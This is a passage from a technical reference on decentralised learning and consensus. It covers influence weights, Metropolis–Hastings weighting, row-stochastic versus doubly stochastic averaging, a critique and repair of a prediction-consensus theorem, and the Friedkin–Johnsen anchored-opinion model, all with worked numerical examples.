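Tian and colleagues also warn against giving accurate learners too much influence. When learner 2 has half the variance of each of the other two, and those two split the remaining influence equally, the group beats the plain average as long as learner 2's influence is between 1/3 and 2/3. Above 2/3, the loss of the others' information outweighs learner 2's accuracy. Choosing the right weights therefore requires knowing who is accurate. Learners can try to estimate this from one another's predictions, as later sections describe, but the weights then depend on the errors, so the variance formula no longer applies directly.

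### When a large crowd is wise

Golub and Jackson call a sequence of ever larger groups *wise* if the agreed value converges to the truth. If the members' signals are independent and correct on average, with variances that stay above some positive level, a sequence is wise exactly when the influence of its most influential member goes to zero.

Let m be the largest influence weight. The sum of squared weights is at least m² and at most m, because each π_i² is at most m π_i and the weights sum to 1. When all variances are s², the variance of the agreed value is s² times this sum, so it goes to zero exactly when m does. In a star of N learners, the hub's influence is N/(3N − 2), which never falls below 1/3. Even with a million outer learners, the variance would be about s²/9.

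For equal weights and two-way links, the condition is that the largest degree becomes negligible compared with the sum of all degrees. In other networks, the obstacle can be a group rather than a single learner. Golub and Jackson show that a crowd is not wise if it contains a *prominent* group, meaning a group of bounded size to which everybody outside gives at least some fixed weight, directly or through others, however large the crowd becomes. Their sufficient conditions for wisdom rule out small groups that receive far more weight than they give out, and small groups that give too little weight to the rest.

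Speed is a separate matter. Golub and Jackson note that a society can have any combination of speed and accuracy, and groups of 100 learners illustrate this:

| 100 learners | Largest influence | Variance of the agreed value | Rounds for a thousandfold reduction in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform averaging | 0.01 | 0.01 s² | 1 |
| Ring, Metropolis weights | 0.01 | 0.01 s² | 5,248 |
| Star, equal weights | 0.34 | 0.117 s² | about 10 |
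| Star, weights proportional to 1/degree | 0.019 | 0.0101 s² | about 350 |
| Star, Metropolis weights | 0.01 | 0.01 s² | 688 |
| One stubborn learner, others give it 0.001 | 1 | s² | about 6,900 |

The fourth row follows an idea from *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023), which finds that favouring popular neighbours makes a crowd unwise, while discounting them promotes wisdom. On the star, the discount almost removes the hub's excess influence. It also slows the group down, because the outer learners hear from one another only through the hub.

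These results assume that every learner starts with an estimate. A learner that has never seen a class of images has no useful estimate for it and might adopt the first one that reaches it. According to *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), the influence of an informed agent then depends roughly on how many agents are closer to it than to any other informed agent, weighted by their degrees. Suppose ten neighbouring learners on a ring of 100 are informed and the other 90 are not. The two at the ends each get a weight of 0.46 in the consensus, and the eight between them get 0.01 each. The variance of the consensus is then 0.424 s², while weighting ten independent estimates equally would give 0.1 s².

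### Building weights for a chosen influence

Suppose four learners estimate the same quantity from 30,000, 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples from the same source. Each estimate's variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the best influence weights are π = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1). Equal weights would give a variance 25% higher. If every learner received all the others' estimates, each could use π as its row of the averaging matrix, and they would agree after one round. In a ring, however, learners 1 and 3 cannot exchange estimates directly, and neither can learners 2 and 4, so no learner can use π as its row.

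The Metropolis–Hastings rule constructs suitable weights from local information. Let d_i be the number of learner i's neighbours, not counting itself. Learner i gives each neighbour j the weight

w_ij = (1/d_i) × min(1, π_j d_i / (π_i d_j))

and keeps the rest for itself. It needs to know only its own d and π and those of its neighbours. Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Distributed Estimation and Learning over Heterogeneous Networks*, use this rule to make each agent's influence equal its share of the data, which gives the minimum-variance estimate.

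The rule works because π_i w_ij is the smaller of π_i/d_i and π_j/d_j, which stays the same if i and j trade places. So π_i w_ij = π_j w_ji for every pair. Summing both sides over i gives entry j of πW on the left and π_j times the sum of row j on the right. Row j sums to 1, so π = πW.

On the ring of four, every learner has two neighbours, and the rule gives these weights:

| | Weight on learner 1 | Weight on learner 2 | Weight on learner 3 | Weight on learner 4 |
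|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Learner 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Learner 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Learner 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Learners 1 and 3 give learner 4 a third of the weight they give learner 2. The last column then sums to 0.3 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.1 when weighted by influence, as intended. If the learners start at 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, they agree on 0.56 rather than the plain average of 0.5.

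The rule can leave learners with no weight on themselves. With equal influence weights on the same ring, each learner would give 1/2 to each neighbour and nothing to itself, and the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4} would swap values forever. To prevent this, *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) scales all the weights by 1 − ε and adds ε to each self-weight, which leaves π unchanged. In the example, ε = 0.2 also cuts the number of rounds needed for a thousandfold reduction in disagreement from about 18 to about 10.

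### Row-stochastic or doubly stochastic weights in training

Learners that average their parameters during training can also give some learners more influence than others. Suppose the goal is one model that minimises a weighted sum of the learners' losses, where learner i's loss has weight π_i, such as its share of the data. Each learner i can multiply its loss by Nπ_i and average with doubly stochastic weights, or all learners can leave their losses unchanged and average with row-stochastic weights that have influence π.

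Earlier work had shown that both methods have the same objective, a weighted loss, and Liu, Kong and colleagues compare how fast they reduce the error. Both methods use gradient tracking, in which each learner keeps a running estimate of the group's gradient, the direction that most increases the loss. The paper's upper bounds on the error shrink at the same rate in the number of steps, but the bound for doubly stochastic weights contains extra factors. These include the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest and the square of the largest Nπ_i, which are 3 and 1.44 for π = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1).

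The extra factors come from how one measures disagreement. When some learners count more in the loss, so do their deviations from the average, and the natural measure therefore weights the squared deviations by π. Under this measure, the Metropolis–Hastings matrix behaves like a symmetric one, and each round of averaging multiplies disagreement by at most the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue modulus. A doubly stochastic matrix generally lacks this property and can temporarily increase the measured disagreement. Multiplying the losses also makes the most heavily weighted learners take larger steps away from the group.

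Row-stochastic weights can therefore do better than doubly stochastic ones even with a smaller spectral gap. The paper's sufficient condition is that their gap be at least the doubly stochastic gap divided by the square root of the largest Nπ_i, up to a constant slightly above 1. If the largest Nπ_i is 4, a little over half the doubly stochastic gap is enough. On the ring of four with ε = 0.5, the gaps are 1/3 for the row-stochastic matrix and 1/2 for the doubly stochastic one. The largest Nπ_i is 1.2, so the condition requires a gap of at least 0.456. The row-stochastic gap is smaller than that, so the condition doesn't guarantee that the row-stochastic matrix does better here.

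A designer who can choose the graph should give each learner a number of neighbours proportional to its weight. In one 32-learner case, row-stochastic weights on such a graph had a gap of 0.343, against 0.040 for doubly stochastic weights on the same graph. On an ordinary ring of 32 learners, doubly stochastic weights had the larger gap, 0.013 against 0.004.

Row-stochastic weights did better than doubly stochastic weights in all the paper's experiments, which covered least-squares problems with 16 to 64 learners and image classification with 16 and 32. The image experiments divided one dataset at random, so the learners had different amounts of data but not different kinds. The paper compares upper bounds for one algorithm on two-way links, so it does not claim that row-stochastic weights beat every possible doubly stochastic method. If all learners should count equally, the two methods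 are the same.

### Removing the bias of changing weights

Learners sometimes need the plain average but cannot construct doubly stochastic weights. For example, a learner that broadcasts by radio doesn't know which learners received its message. Each receiver can still make its own row sum to 1, but no learner can control the column sums. *Achieving Linear Speedup and Near-Optimal Complexity for Decentralized Optimization over Row-stochastic Networks* (2025) describes how this pulls the group towards the data of the most influential learners during training.

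With fixed weights, learners can correct for unequal influence. Learner i tracks its row of W^t, where its own entry tends to its influence π_i, and divides its contribution by Nπ_i. With changing weights, this correction fails because π also depends on future rounds. If senders know how many learners receive each message, they can make the columns sum to 1 instead. Learners then apply the same updates to a second number that starts at 1 for everyone, and the ratio of the first number to the second tends to the plain average. But if a single message is lost, a column no longer sums to 1.

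Liang, Song and Yuan (2025), in *Decentralized Optimization over Time-Varying Row-Stochastic Digraphs*, solve the problem by controlling the influence weights instead of estimating them. In their method, PULM (Pull with Memory), each learner tracks each starting value's share of its current value. After every round of averaging, it adds or subtracts some of its own starting value so that this value's share is exactly 1/N again.

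In round 1 of the running example, learner 1 gets 0.69, and its own starting value of 0.9 has a weight of 0.6 in that result. To reduce the weight to 1/3, it subtracts (0.6 − 1/3) × 0.9 = 0.24, which leaves 0.45. Learners 2 and 3 end the round with 0.40 and 0.38.

This leads to the plain average because each learner's starting value ends up with a 1/3 share in everyone's current value. For learner 1's starting value, learner 1 always resets its own share to 1/3, while the other two average theirs with the group. Learner 1 therefore acts like a single stubborn learner, and the other shares converge to 1/3. The same happens for the starting values of learners 2 and 3, so every learner's value tends to 0.6.

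Liang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially under the conditions of the previous section's theorem with windows. Learners also need to know N and have distinct index numbers. Each message contains N extra numbers, a 10% increase for 100 learners with a thousand predictions each. Liang and colleagues also use the method within gradient descent to obtain the first algorithm that converges exactly using only row-stochastic weights that change over time.

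PULM converges more slowly than ordinary averaging. In the running example, it takes about 41 rounds to reduce the error a thousandfold, compared with 10 for ordinary averaging, which converges to 0.557. Its intermediate values can also be misleading, because the shares do not sum to 1 until the end. If all three learners started at 0.9, each would hold 0.66 after one round, so a group that uses PULM on predictions has to run it nearly to convergence. The same argument works for values other than 1/N. If each learner i resets its own share to a chosen π_i instead, the group converges to the average with those influence weights.

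## From averaging to learning: the theorem on prediction consensus

In the examples so far, somebody chose the weights, and each learner's new value was exactly the average it had computed. Learners that train on one another's predictions must work out the weights themselves, usually without knowing who is right, and can only move towards the average by training on it. Fan and colleagues state a theorem that the predictions of such learners on the shared inputs X\* still come to agree. As stated, the theorem is false for some of the weights it allows, and its proof has a gap at that point, but the gap can be closed for the weights that their method uses.

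### Pooling predictions without retraining

An earlier method, *Test-time collective prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues, 2021), avoids the difficulty by combining the predictions of models that are already trained, one test input at a time. Agent i finds the labelled examples in its own data closest to the test input, runs every agent's model on them and measures each model's mean squared error. Its weight on agent j is proportional to 1 divided by the error of agent j's model, so errors of 1, 2 and 4 give weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The agents then average their predictions repeatedly with these weights until they agree.

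The weights stay fixed during the averaging, and they are positive as long as every error is finite and above zero, so the theorem for one matrix guarantees agreement. Each update is an exact average because the models never change. If labels follow the same rule in every agent's data, then with enough data near the test input, all agents measure nearly the same errors, and the rows of the matrix become nearly identical. The influence weights are then proportional to 1/error. As in the previous section, these are the best weights for unbiased models with uncorrelated errors.

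Pooling predictions at test time improves the group's answer but leaves every model unchanged. In Francesco Farina's *Collective Learning* (2019), agents train on the pooled predictions. Each agent averages its own and its neighbours' predictions for a shared unlabelled example, converts the average into a label and updates its model on it. According to Fan and colleagues, the weights in that scheme come from accuracy on local validation data, which suits only a target that matches the learners' combined data. They want learners to do well on a target that may differ from what any of them trained on, so they compute the weights from predictions on X\*, for which no learner has labels.

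### One round of the algorithm

In each round, every learner i does the following:

1. It runs its model on X\* and sends the resulting class probabilities to all the others.
2. It computes a trust weight w_ij for every learner j, including itself, from the predictions on X\*.
3. It forms a pseudo-label for each shared input, ψ_i = w_i1 ŷ_1 + … + w_iN ŷ_N, where ŷ_j is learner j's prediction.
4. It trains its model to minimise the loss on its own labelled data plus λ times the disagreement between its predictions on X\* and ψ_i.

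For regression, the disagreement is the distance between predictions and pseudo-labels. For classification, it is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the target probabilities. The number λ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels relative to the learner's own data.

In the image experiments, Fan and colleagues set λ to 0 for the first five rounds and to 0.5 after that, so that the learners train alone until their predictions are informative enough to compare. In each round, each learner makes five passes over its local data. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, X\* contains 5% of the images, with every class equally represented. For the skin-lesion images, each of the six hospitals contributes 50 images to X\*.

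The trust weights depend on cosine similarity. Take the lists of class probabilities that two learners give for the same input, multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists (the square roots of their sums of squares). The result is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if the learners put nearly all their probability on different classes. Then

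γ_ij = average over all x in X\* of β_i(x) × cos(f_i(x), f_j(x)), and w_ij = γ_ij / (γ_i1 + … + γ_iN),

where f_i(x) is learner i's list of class probabilities for x. Every learner is perfectly similar to itself, so no learner gives anyone more weight than itself.

The confidence factor β_i(x) is 1 divided by the entropy of learner i's prediction. The entropy is low when the learner puts most of its probability on one class. If learner i gives two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 on one input and 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the entropies are 0.056 and 0.673, so similarity on the first input counts twelve times as much as on the second. Fan and colleagues justify the factor in their main text by the confidence of the other learner, j, but their formula and appendix use the confidence of learner i, which assigns the weights. They show that the factor lowers a good learner's trust in a bad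 one if the bad learner's relative similarity is lower on the inputs where the good learner is confident.

We apply the rule to the three learners of the running example, assuming that X\* contains a single image and each learner reproduces its pseudo-label exactly. With one image, β_i is the same for every j and cancels.

| | Round 1 weight on learner 1 | On learner 2 | On learner 3 | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
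|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 0.420 | 0.207 | 0.373 | 0.9 | 0.664 | 0.602 |
| Learner 2 | 0.212 | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.3 | 0.535 | 0.601 |
| Learner 3 | 0.326 | 0.307 | 0.367 | 0.6 | 0.606 | 0.601 |

The spread falls from 0.6 to 0.129 and then to about 0.001. With the fixed weights of the first section, it was still 0.078 after two rounds. Agreement speeds up because the learners recompute their weights. Once their predictions are similar, every cosine is close to 1 and every weight is close to 1/3.

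### How training becomes multiplication

By Theorem 1 of Fan and colleagues, all learners reach the same pseudo-labels on X\* as t grows if three assumptions hold. The models must be over-parameterised, meaning that their training error can reach zero. There must be no concept shift, meaning that the probability of each label, given an input, is the same in every learner's data as in the distribution from which X\* comes. The matrix W(t) must be row-stochastic and positive in every round.

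The first two assumptions serve to remove the training from the problem. Suppose some setting of learner i's parameters fits both its local labels and its pseudo-labels exactly. Both parts of the training objective are then as small as they can be, so any other setting that minimises the objective must fit both exactly as well. After training, learner i's predictions on X\* are therefore equal to ψ_i, and

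ŷ_i(t) = w_i1(t) ŷ_1(t−1) + … + w_iN(t) ŷ_N(t−1).

This is the averaging equation from the first section. The results for changing weights hold for any sequence of matrices, so they apply here even though the weights depend on the predictions.

Fan and colleagues describe the minimum as zero loss. Cross-entropy against a pseudo-label such as (0.7, 0.3) doesn't reach zero, but it is still smallest when the prediction equals the pseudo-label, and the argument needs only that. The argument also implies that any positive λ gives the same outcome. In practice λ does matter, and they chose 0.5 by comparing accuracies on a tenth of CIFAR-10, which suggests that real training stays some way from the idealised version.

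### The proof and its gap

Appendix B of the paper proves the theorem in three steps. First, a product of positive row-stochastic matrices is again positive and row-stochastic. Second, every such product is therefore SIA. Third, the authors apply Wolfowitz's theorem to conclude that the product W(t)…W(1) tends to a matrix with identical rows.

The last step fails because the appendix restates that theorem in a false form. The original takes every factor from one finite set, but the restatement lets the number of different matrices go to infinity. The two learners with fading weights from the section on changing weights satisfy every condition of the restatement, yet they end at 0.25 and 0.75. If two over-parameterised learners used those weights and fitted their pseudo-labels exactly, they would also satisfy every condition of Theorem 1 and never agree. So Theorem 1 needs a stronger condition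 on the weights than positivity in each round, such as a fixed lower bound.

Two other results of Fan and colleagues do not fill the gap. Lemma 1 in Appendix C is the bound by the product of the contraction coefficients, which tends to 1/2 rather than 0 for the fading weights. Claim 3 states that the cosine weights converge to 1/N, which would keep them bounded away from zero from some round on. But its proof uses Theorem 1, so it cannot be used to prove that theorem.

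The gap doesn't affect the simpler version of the method, in which each learner computes its trust weights once, after the five rounds of training alone, and then keeps them. These weights form a single positive matrix, so the theorem on fixed weights is enough.

### A repair for the cosine weights

The following argument is this reference's own. It keeps the assumption of exact fitting and shows that the cosine weights cannot fade.

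Let m be the smallest probability that any learner assigns to any class on any shared input when the exchange begins. Classification networks usually end in a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive probabilities, and X\* is finite, so m is greater than zero. Each later prediction is an average of earlier ones, so no probability falls below m.

Let p and q be two lists of class probabilities whose entries are all at least m. Since the q_c sum to 1, the sum of the products p_c q_c is at least m. Each list has Euclidean length at most 1, because its entries lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. So the cosine of the angle between p and q is between m and 1.

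Write B_i for the average of β_i(x) over X\*. (It is finite, since a prediction with no probability below m has positive entropy.) Then γ_ij is at least m B_i and at most B_i. The sum that divides it is at most N B_i, so

w_ij ≥ m B_i / (N B_i) = m/N.

The confidence factor drops out because it depends only on the learner that assigns the weights. Any two rows now overlap by at least N × m/N = m, and therefore

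τ(W(t)) ≤ 1 − m in every round.

Each round multiplies the spread of every class probability on every shared input by at most 1 − m, so the learners come to agree. The same bound follows from a corollary in *Orientation and Connectivity Based Criteria for Asymptotic Consensus* (Charron-Bost, 2013), which states that one round multiplies the spread by at most 1 minus the sum of the smallest entries in each column of the averaging matrix.

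The theorem guarantees only slow convergence when models are confident. With C classes, m cannot exceed 1/C, so for 100 classes the guaranteed reduction in disagreement is at best 1% per round. If a model gives some class a probability of 0.001, the guarantee falls to 0.1%, and a thousandfold reduction could take about 6,900 rounds. The experiments ran for at most 50.

The learners can agree much faster than this. Suppose two learners disagree about a yes-or-no question, and on every shared input one gives "yes" the probability 1 − m and the other gives it m. Let g be the gap between these two probabilities. The formula then gives each learner a weight of (1 − g²)/2 on the other, so one round multiplies the gap by 1 − (1 − g²) = g². Each round therefore cubes the gap. A gap of 0.998 falls to 0.994, 0.982 and 0.947 in the first three rounds, then drops quickly toward zero.

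| Smallest probability m | Rounds that the bound allows for a thousandfold reduction | Rounds that the two opposed learners need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 688 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 6,905 | 8 |
| 0.000001 | about 6.9 million | 14 |

These learners agree quickly only because they recompute their weights. If they kept their first-round weights, for which m = 0.001, each round would multiply the gap by 0.996. The gap would still be about 0.82 after 50 rounds, and reducing it a thousandfold would take more than 1,700 rounds.

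Mixing a little uniform averaging into the trust weights, as PageRank does, would give a guarantee that does not depend on m.

### When the fit is not exact

The repair doesn't help if learners miss their targets. By the result in the section on changing weights, if every learner misses by at most e and τ never exceeds ρ, the spread ends up no larger than 2e/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 1 − m this is 2e/m. For m = 0.001 and e = 0.01 it equals 20, which is useless as a bound on probabilities. The bound is close to 2e once the weights are nearly uniform, but the learners have to reach that state first. Training can also push a probability below m, so that m no longer limits the later weights.

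A learner is bound to miss if a shared input also appears in its own labelled data. Suppose a hospital keeps training on one of the images that it contributed to X\*, which it has labelled malignant, while the pseudo-label gives malignant a probability of 0.7. No model can return both 1 and 0.7 for the same image. If the image counts once in each part of the objective, the best prediction is

(1 + 0.7λ)/(1 + λ),

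which is 0.9 for λ = 0.5. The hospital's label pulls in the same direction again in the next round.

A correct label and a pseudo-label for the same input can conflict even if there is no concept shift, because pseudo-labels come from models that may be unsure or wrong about the labelling rule that everybody's data follow. Conversely, if no shared input has a local label, a flexible enough model can fit both sets of targets even when the learners' labels follow different rules. Whether such a model can fit both sets exactly therefore depends on the targets for inputs that occur in both. Concept shift has more to do with whether the agreed labels are any good.

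Fan and colleagues tested four learners that fit curves to points, one of which was too simple for its target. Three used polynomials of degree 4, and the fourth used a straight line. After 50 rounds with the cosine weights, the straight line still fitted poorly, while the other three agreed with one another. With equal weights, the straight line also made the others fit worse in regions where they could have done well. Fan and colleagues do not claim that such mixed groups reach agreement.

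Large networks often miss their targets even though a perfect solution exists. In distillation, a student model is trained to reproduce a teacher model's predictions. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained a student on CIFAR-100 to copy a teacher. Both were ResNet-20 networks, so the teacher's own parameters would have been a perfect solution. The student's most likely class matched the teacher's on 78.95% of its training images after 300 passes over the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000 passes. The student matched almost perfectly when the teacher's parameters made up at least 37.5% of the mixture it started from, but not when they made up 25% or less.

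The CIFAR learners in the prediction-consensus experiments are also ResNet-20 networks, and they get five passes per round. Their task is easier in that each pseudo-label already contains a good share of the learner's own prediction, but harder in that they have to fit their local labels at the same time. More recently, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied the amount of training data across several datasets and also found that students never fully agreed with their teachers on test data.

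There is also theory that doesn't assume exact fitting. Achanta and Reed (2026), in *TallyTrain*, study learners that send only their most likely class for each shared example and then train towards the shares of the votes. Let D be the average divergence between the predictions of two learners. Their lemma states that a gradient step towards the votes changes D so that

new D ≤ (1 − (1 − α)ημ) × old D + η²σ²/b.

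Here η is the step size, α the share of the objective that goes to true labels, μ a constant for how sharply the divergence curves, σ² the noise in the gradient and b the smallest class probability allowed. The first term is a contraction, like τ. The second comes from noise added at every step, so the bound levels off at ησ²/(b(1 − α)μ) instead of zero. Halving the step size halves this floor but also roughly halves the speed of convergence. As with m in the repair, the guarantee weakens as the models become more confident, because b, which is in the denominator, gets smaller.

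Achanta and Reed only sketch the proof, covering the step towards the votes but not the five steps on private data that come before it in each round. They also point out that the lemma bounds agreement, not correctness. When the shared examples have no labels, their learners can come to agree on a wrong answer. To prevent this, Achanta and Reed fade out the disagreement term after a while, and from then on each learner trains alone, with nothing to keep the learners in agreement.

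Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Trust?*, measure each learner's distance to a good model instead of the distance between learners. In their setting, a server pools the predictions and each learner takes gradient steps towards the pooled ones. The bound on the error of the pooled predictions is the previous section's variance formula, including the sum of squared weights and the correlation, plus a bias term. Training brings a learner only to within a distance of the best model that depends on this error. The analysis covers one round with fixed targets. Kovalchuk and colleagues note that steady improvement over several rounds is not guaranteed in the worst case without further restrictions on how learners change their models in private training.

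### Agreement on the shared inputs only

Even a perfect version of Theorem 1 would concern nothing but predictions on X\*. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with three learners that fit curves to noisy samples of

0.5x³ + 0.3x² − 5x + 4.

The three learners each have 50 points, scattered around x = −2, 0 and 2 respectively, with random errors of standard deviation 1. The shared inputs X\* are 50 evenly spaced values from −4 to 4. All trust weights are 1/3, λ is 1, and each learner fits a polynomial of degree 4. Where a learner has plenty of data, it stays close to them and pulls the pseudo-labels towards its own curve, and where it has little, it follows the pseudo-labels. From about round 20 the three curves coincide on X\*, but their coefficients differ, and the curves separate over a wider range of x.

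The models in this example are not over-parameterised in the sense of the theorem, because a polynomial of degree 4 has only five coefficients and cannot pass through 50 noisy points. They could fit the pseudo-labels alone exactly, since an average of such polynomials is another one, and with equal weights they would then agree after one round, not twenty. If each learner minimises its objective fully, it misses the pseudo-labels because it is also fitting its own points.

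The agreement on X\* also cannot be exact. Two polynomials of degree 4 that agree at five inputs are identical, so curves with different coefficients must differ slightly on most of the 50 shared inputs. These small differences can grow quickly outside the range. By a classical result of Chebyshev, two such curves that stay within 0.01 of each other from −4 to 4 can be as much as 0.97 apart at x = 8.

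Learners with different models can agree exactly on the shared inputs only if their predictions there don't determine the model. Suppose X\* consists of −1, 0 and 1, and one learner's curve is another's plus x³ − x. That term is zero at all three shared inputs, so the two learners would agree perfectly in every round of the algorithm, but at x = 2 they differ by 6. Large networks are flexible enough for this to happen. Two of them can also compute the same function with different parameters, as in the example with u and v in the first section.

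Stanton and colleagues found a similar case with networks. They added 50,000 synthetic images to the CIFAR-100 training images and trained a ResNet-56 to copy another ResNet-56 on all of them. The student agreed with the teacher on 95% of these images, but on fewer than 80% of new test images. If two learners in a consensus scheme behaved like this, a check on X\* would overstate their agreement elsewhere.

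A larger X\* helps if it resembles the inputs the learners will later see. Achanta and Reed argue that agreement carries over to test inputs that the shared set covers, and use 2,000 shared examples for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100. Stanton and colleagues found that adding synthetic images similar to the training data made the student match the teacher better on new images, while adding pure noise or images from unrelated datasets made the match worse.

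## When local data keep pulling: disagreement that averaging does not remove

If a learner's own data conflict with the pseudo-labels, the learner cannot reach the exact fit that Theorem 1 assumes, and it makes the same compromise in every round. The spread then stops shrinking at some level above zero, even if the weights meet every condition in the previous sections.

### Two learners with different answers

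Suppose each learner's model is a single number x. Learner 1's own data fit best at u_1 = 0, and learner 2's at u_2 = 1. In each round both receive the plain average m of their current values, and learner i picks the x that minimises

(x − u_i)² + λ(x − m)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives x_i = (u_i + λm)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, learners that start at 0 and 1 move to 0.25 and 0.75. Their average is still 0.5, so they stay there in every later round. For any λ, the final gap in this example is 1/(1 + λ). The value λ = 0.5 from the image experiments of Fan and colleagues would leave two thirds of the gap, and reducing it to a tenth requires λ = 9.

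The two learners with fading weights also ended at 0.25 and 0.75, but they failed to agree because they mixed too little. Here the mixing matrix has identical rows in every round, so no matrix could mix better. Starting in agreement doesn't prevent disagreement. If both learners start at 0.9, they hold 0.45 and 0.95 after one round and 0.35 and 0.85 after two, and they continue toward 0.25 and 0.75. Averaging alone would have kept both at 0.9.

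### The model with anchors

With any mixing matrix W in place of the plain average, and a = λ/(1 + λ), the update becomes

x(t) = a W x(t−1) + (1 − a) u.

The vector u contains the learners' anchors, the values to which their own data pull them back. The equation comes from sociology, where Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) used it to model opinions in *Social influence and opinions*. In their model, outside conditions such as a person's characteristics determine the person's first opinion and keep influencing it in every later period, along with other people. Proskurnikov, Tempo and colleagues (2017), in *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents*, report that experiments with real groups have supported the model.

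Applying the update t times gives

x(t) = a^t W^t x(0) + (1 − a)(u + aWu + a²W²u + … + a^(t−1) W^(t−1) u).

The first term goes to zero, so the starting values, which alone determined the outcome in plain averaging, drop out. The rest converges to Vu, where V = (1 − a)(I − aW)^(−1) and I is the identity matrix. V is row-stochastic because it is a weighted average of the powers of W, with weights (1 − a)a^k. Each learner therefore ends at a weighted average of the anchors, but the rows of V generally differ, so the learners' final values generally differ too.

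As in the section on changing weights, we can trace a learner's value back through the group along a random history. The history now stops with probability 1 − a at each step and ends at the anchor of the learner it has reached. It makes λ jumps on average, so when λ = 1 a learner's final value depends mostly on its own anchor and those of its nearest sources.

Friedkin and Johnsen also prove that V tends to the limit of W^t as a tends to 1, provided W^t has a limit. The models of French, Harary and DeGroot are the limiting case in which the weight on the anchors goes to zero. Friedkin and Johnsen use their model to argue that conformity and lasting conflict need no separate theories, since the same process produces either one, depending on how far apart people's initial opinions are and how strongly they influence one another.

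The contraction argument still works for the averaging part. Subtracting one learner's new value from another's gives

new spread ≤ a τ(W) × old spread + (1 − a) × spread of the anchors.

The spread would go to zero even faster than before without the last term, but with it the spread settles at no more than the anchors' spread divided by 1 + λ(1 − τ(W)). In the running example, if the starting values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 are also the anchors and λ = 1, the bound is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The learners settle at 0.771, 0.406 and 0.571, a spread of 0.365.

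None of this contradicts the theorem for fixed weights, because an anchor is equivalent to a stubborn learner that always holds u_i and that only learner i gives weight to. N anchored learners therefore form a group of 2N, in which each of the N stubborn learners is a closed group of one. The whole group agrees only if all the stubborn learners hold the same value.

### How much disagreement survives

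Without anchors, the eigenvalues of W affected only the speed of agreement. With anchors they also determine how much disagreement remains. If a pattern of disagreement among the anchors is an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue μ, the learners' final values contain that pattern multiplied by

1/(1 + λ(1 − μ)).

The table gives this factor for the slowest pattern in several groups from earlier sections.

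| Group | Spectral gap 1 − μ | Share left, λ = 1 | Share left, λ = 10 | Share left, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform averaging | 1 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Running example | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.020 |
| Ring of 10 | 0.127 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.073 |
| Ring of 100 | 0.0013 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.88 |

On the ring of 100 learners, if the data on one half favour higher values than the data on the other, the exchange barely reduces the difference. Reducing it tenfold would require a λ of about 6,800.

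The group still settles quickly. Each round multiplies the learners' distance from their final values by at most a, whatever the graph. With λ = 1, a is one half, so ten rounds cut that distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value, even on the ring of 100. Without anchors, the same ring needed more than 5,000 rounds to agree. An engineer who sees the predictions stop changing after ten rounds therefore cannot conclude that the learners agree.

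With anchors, the values also converge without aperiodicity. The two learners who would otherwise swap values forever settle if they are anchored at 0 and 1. With a = 1/2, they end at 1/3 and 2/3.

### Unequal and changing anchors

Proskurnikov and colleagues let each learner have its own degree of attachment to its anchor, including none. If every learner is either anchored or can reach an anchored learner, the values converge, and the learners agree exactly when all the anchored ones have the same anchor. So if only one learner is anchored and all the others can reach it, the whole group converges to its anchor, however weak the attachment. Suppose 100 learners average uniformly and one of them puts a weight of 0.001 on its anchor in every round. The group converges to that anchor, but takes about 69,000 rounds to cover half the distance. If one hospital kept training on its own labels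 while the others only imitated, the group would drift in the same way.

If the weights or attachments change between rounds, the values may never settle. For example, a group that switches between two sets of weights, keeping each for long enough, moves back and forth between two limits. Proskurnikov and colleagues prove that the values still end up within the range of the anchors, as long as the effect of the starting values dies out.

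That condition can fail, for the same reason as with the alternating matrices A and B. In one of their examples, learner 1 returns to its anchor in even rounds while learner 2 copies learner 1's old value, and in odd rounds they swap roles. Learner 1's starting value passes to learner 2 and back forever, although either rule, applied in every round, would have erased it. The conditions from the theorem with windows rule this out if we add a stubborn learner to represent the anchors and require that everyone can reach it within each window.

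### Averaging parameters between gradient steps

Learners that share an architecture can average their parameters while each takes small gradient steps to reduce its own loss. Yuan, Ling and Yin (2013), in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, study the update in which learner i takes the weighted average of its own and its neighbours' parameters and subtracts η times the gradient of its own loss. For the loss (x − u_i)²/2, the gradient at x_i is x_i − u_i.

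Under uniform averaging, the two learners with u = 0 and u = 1 both start the round from m, and learner i subtracts η(x_i − u_i). The new gap is η minus η times the old gap, so it settles at

η/(1 + η),

which is about 0.09 for η = 0.1 and about 0.01 for η = 0.01. The gap vanishes as η does, because the step size scales down the pull of the data but not the averaging.

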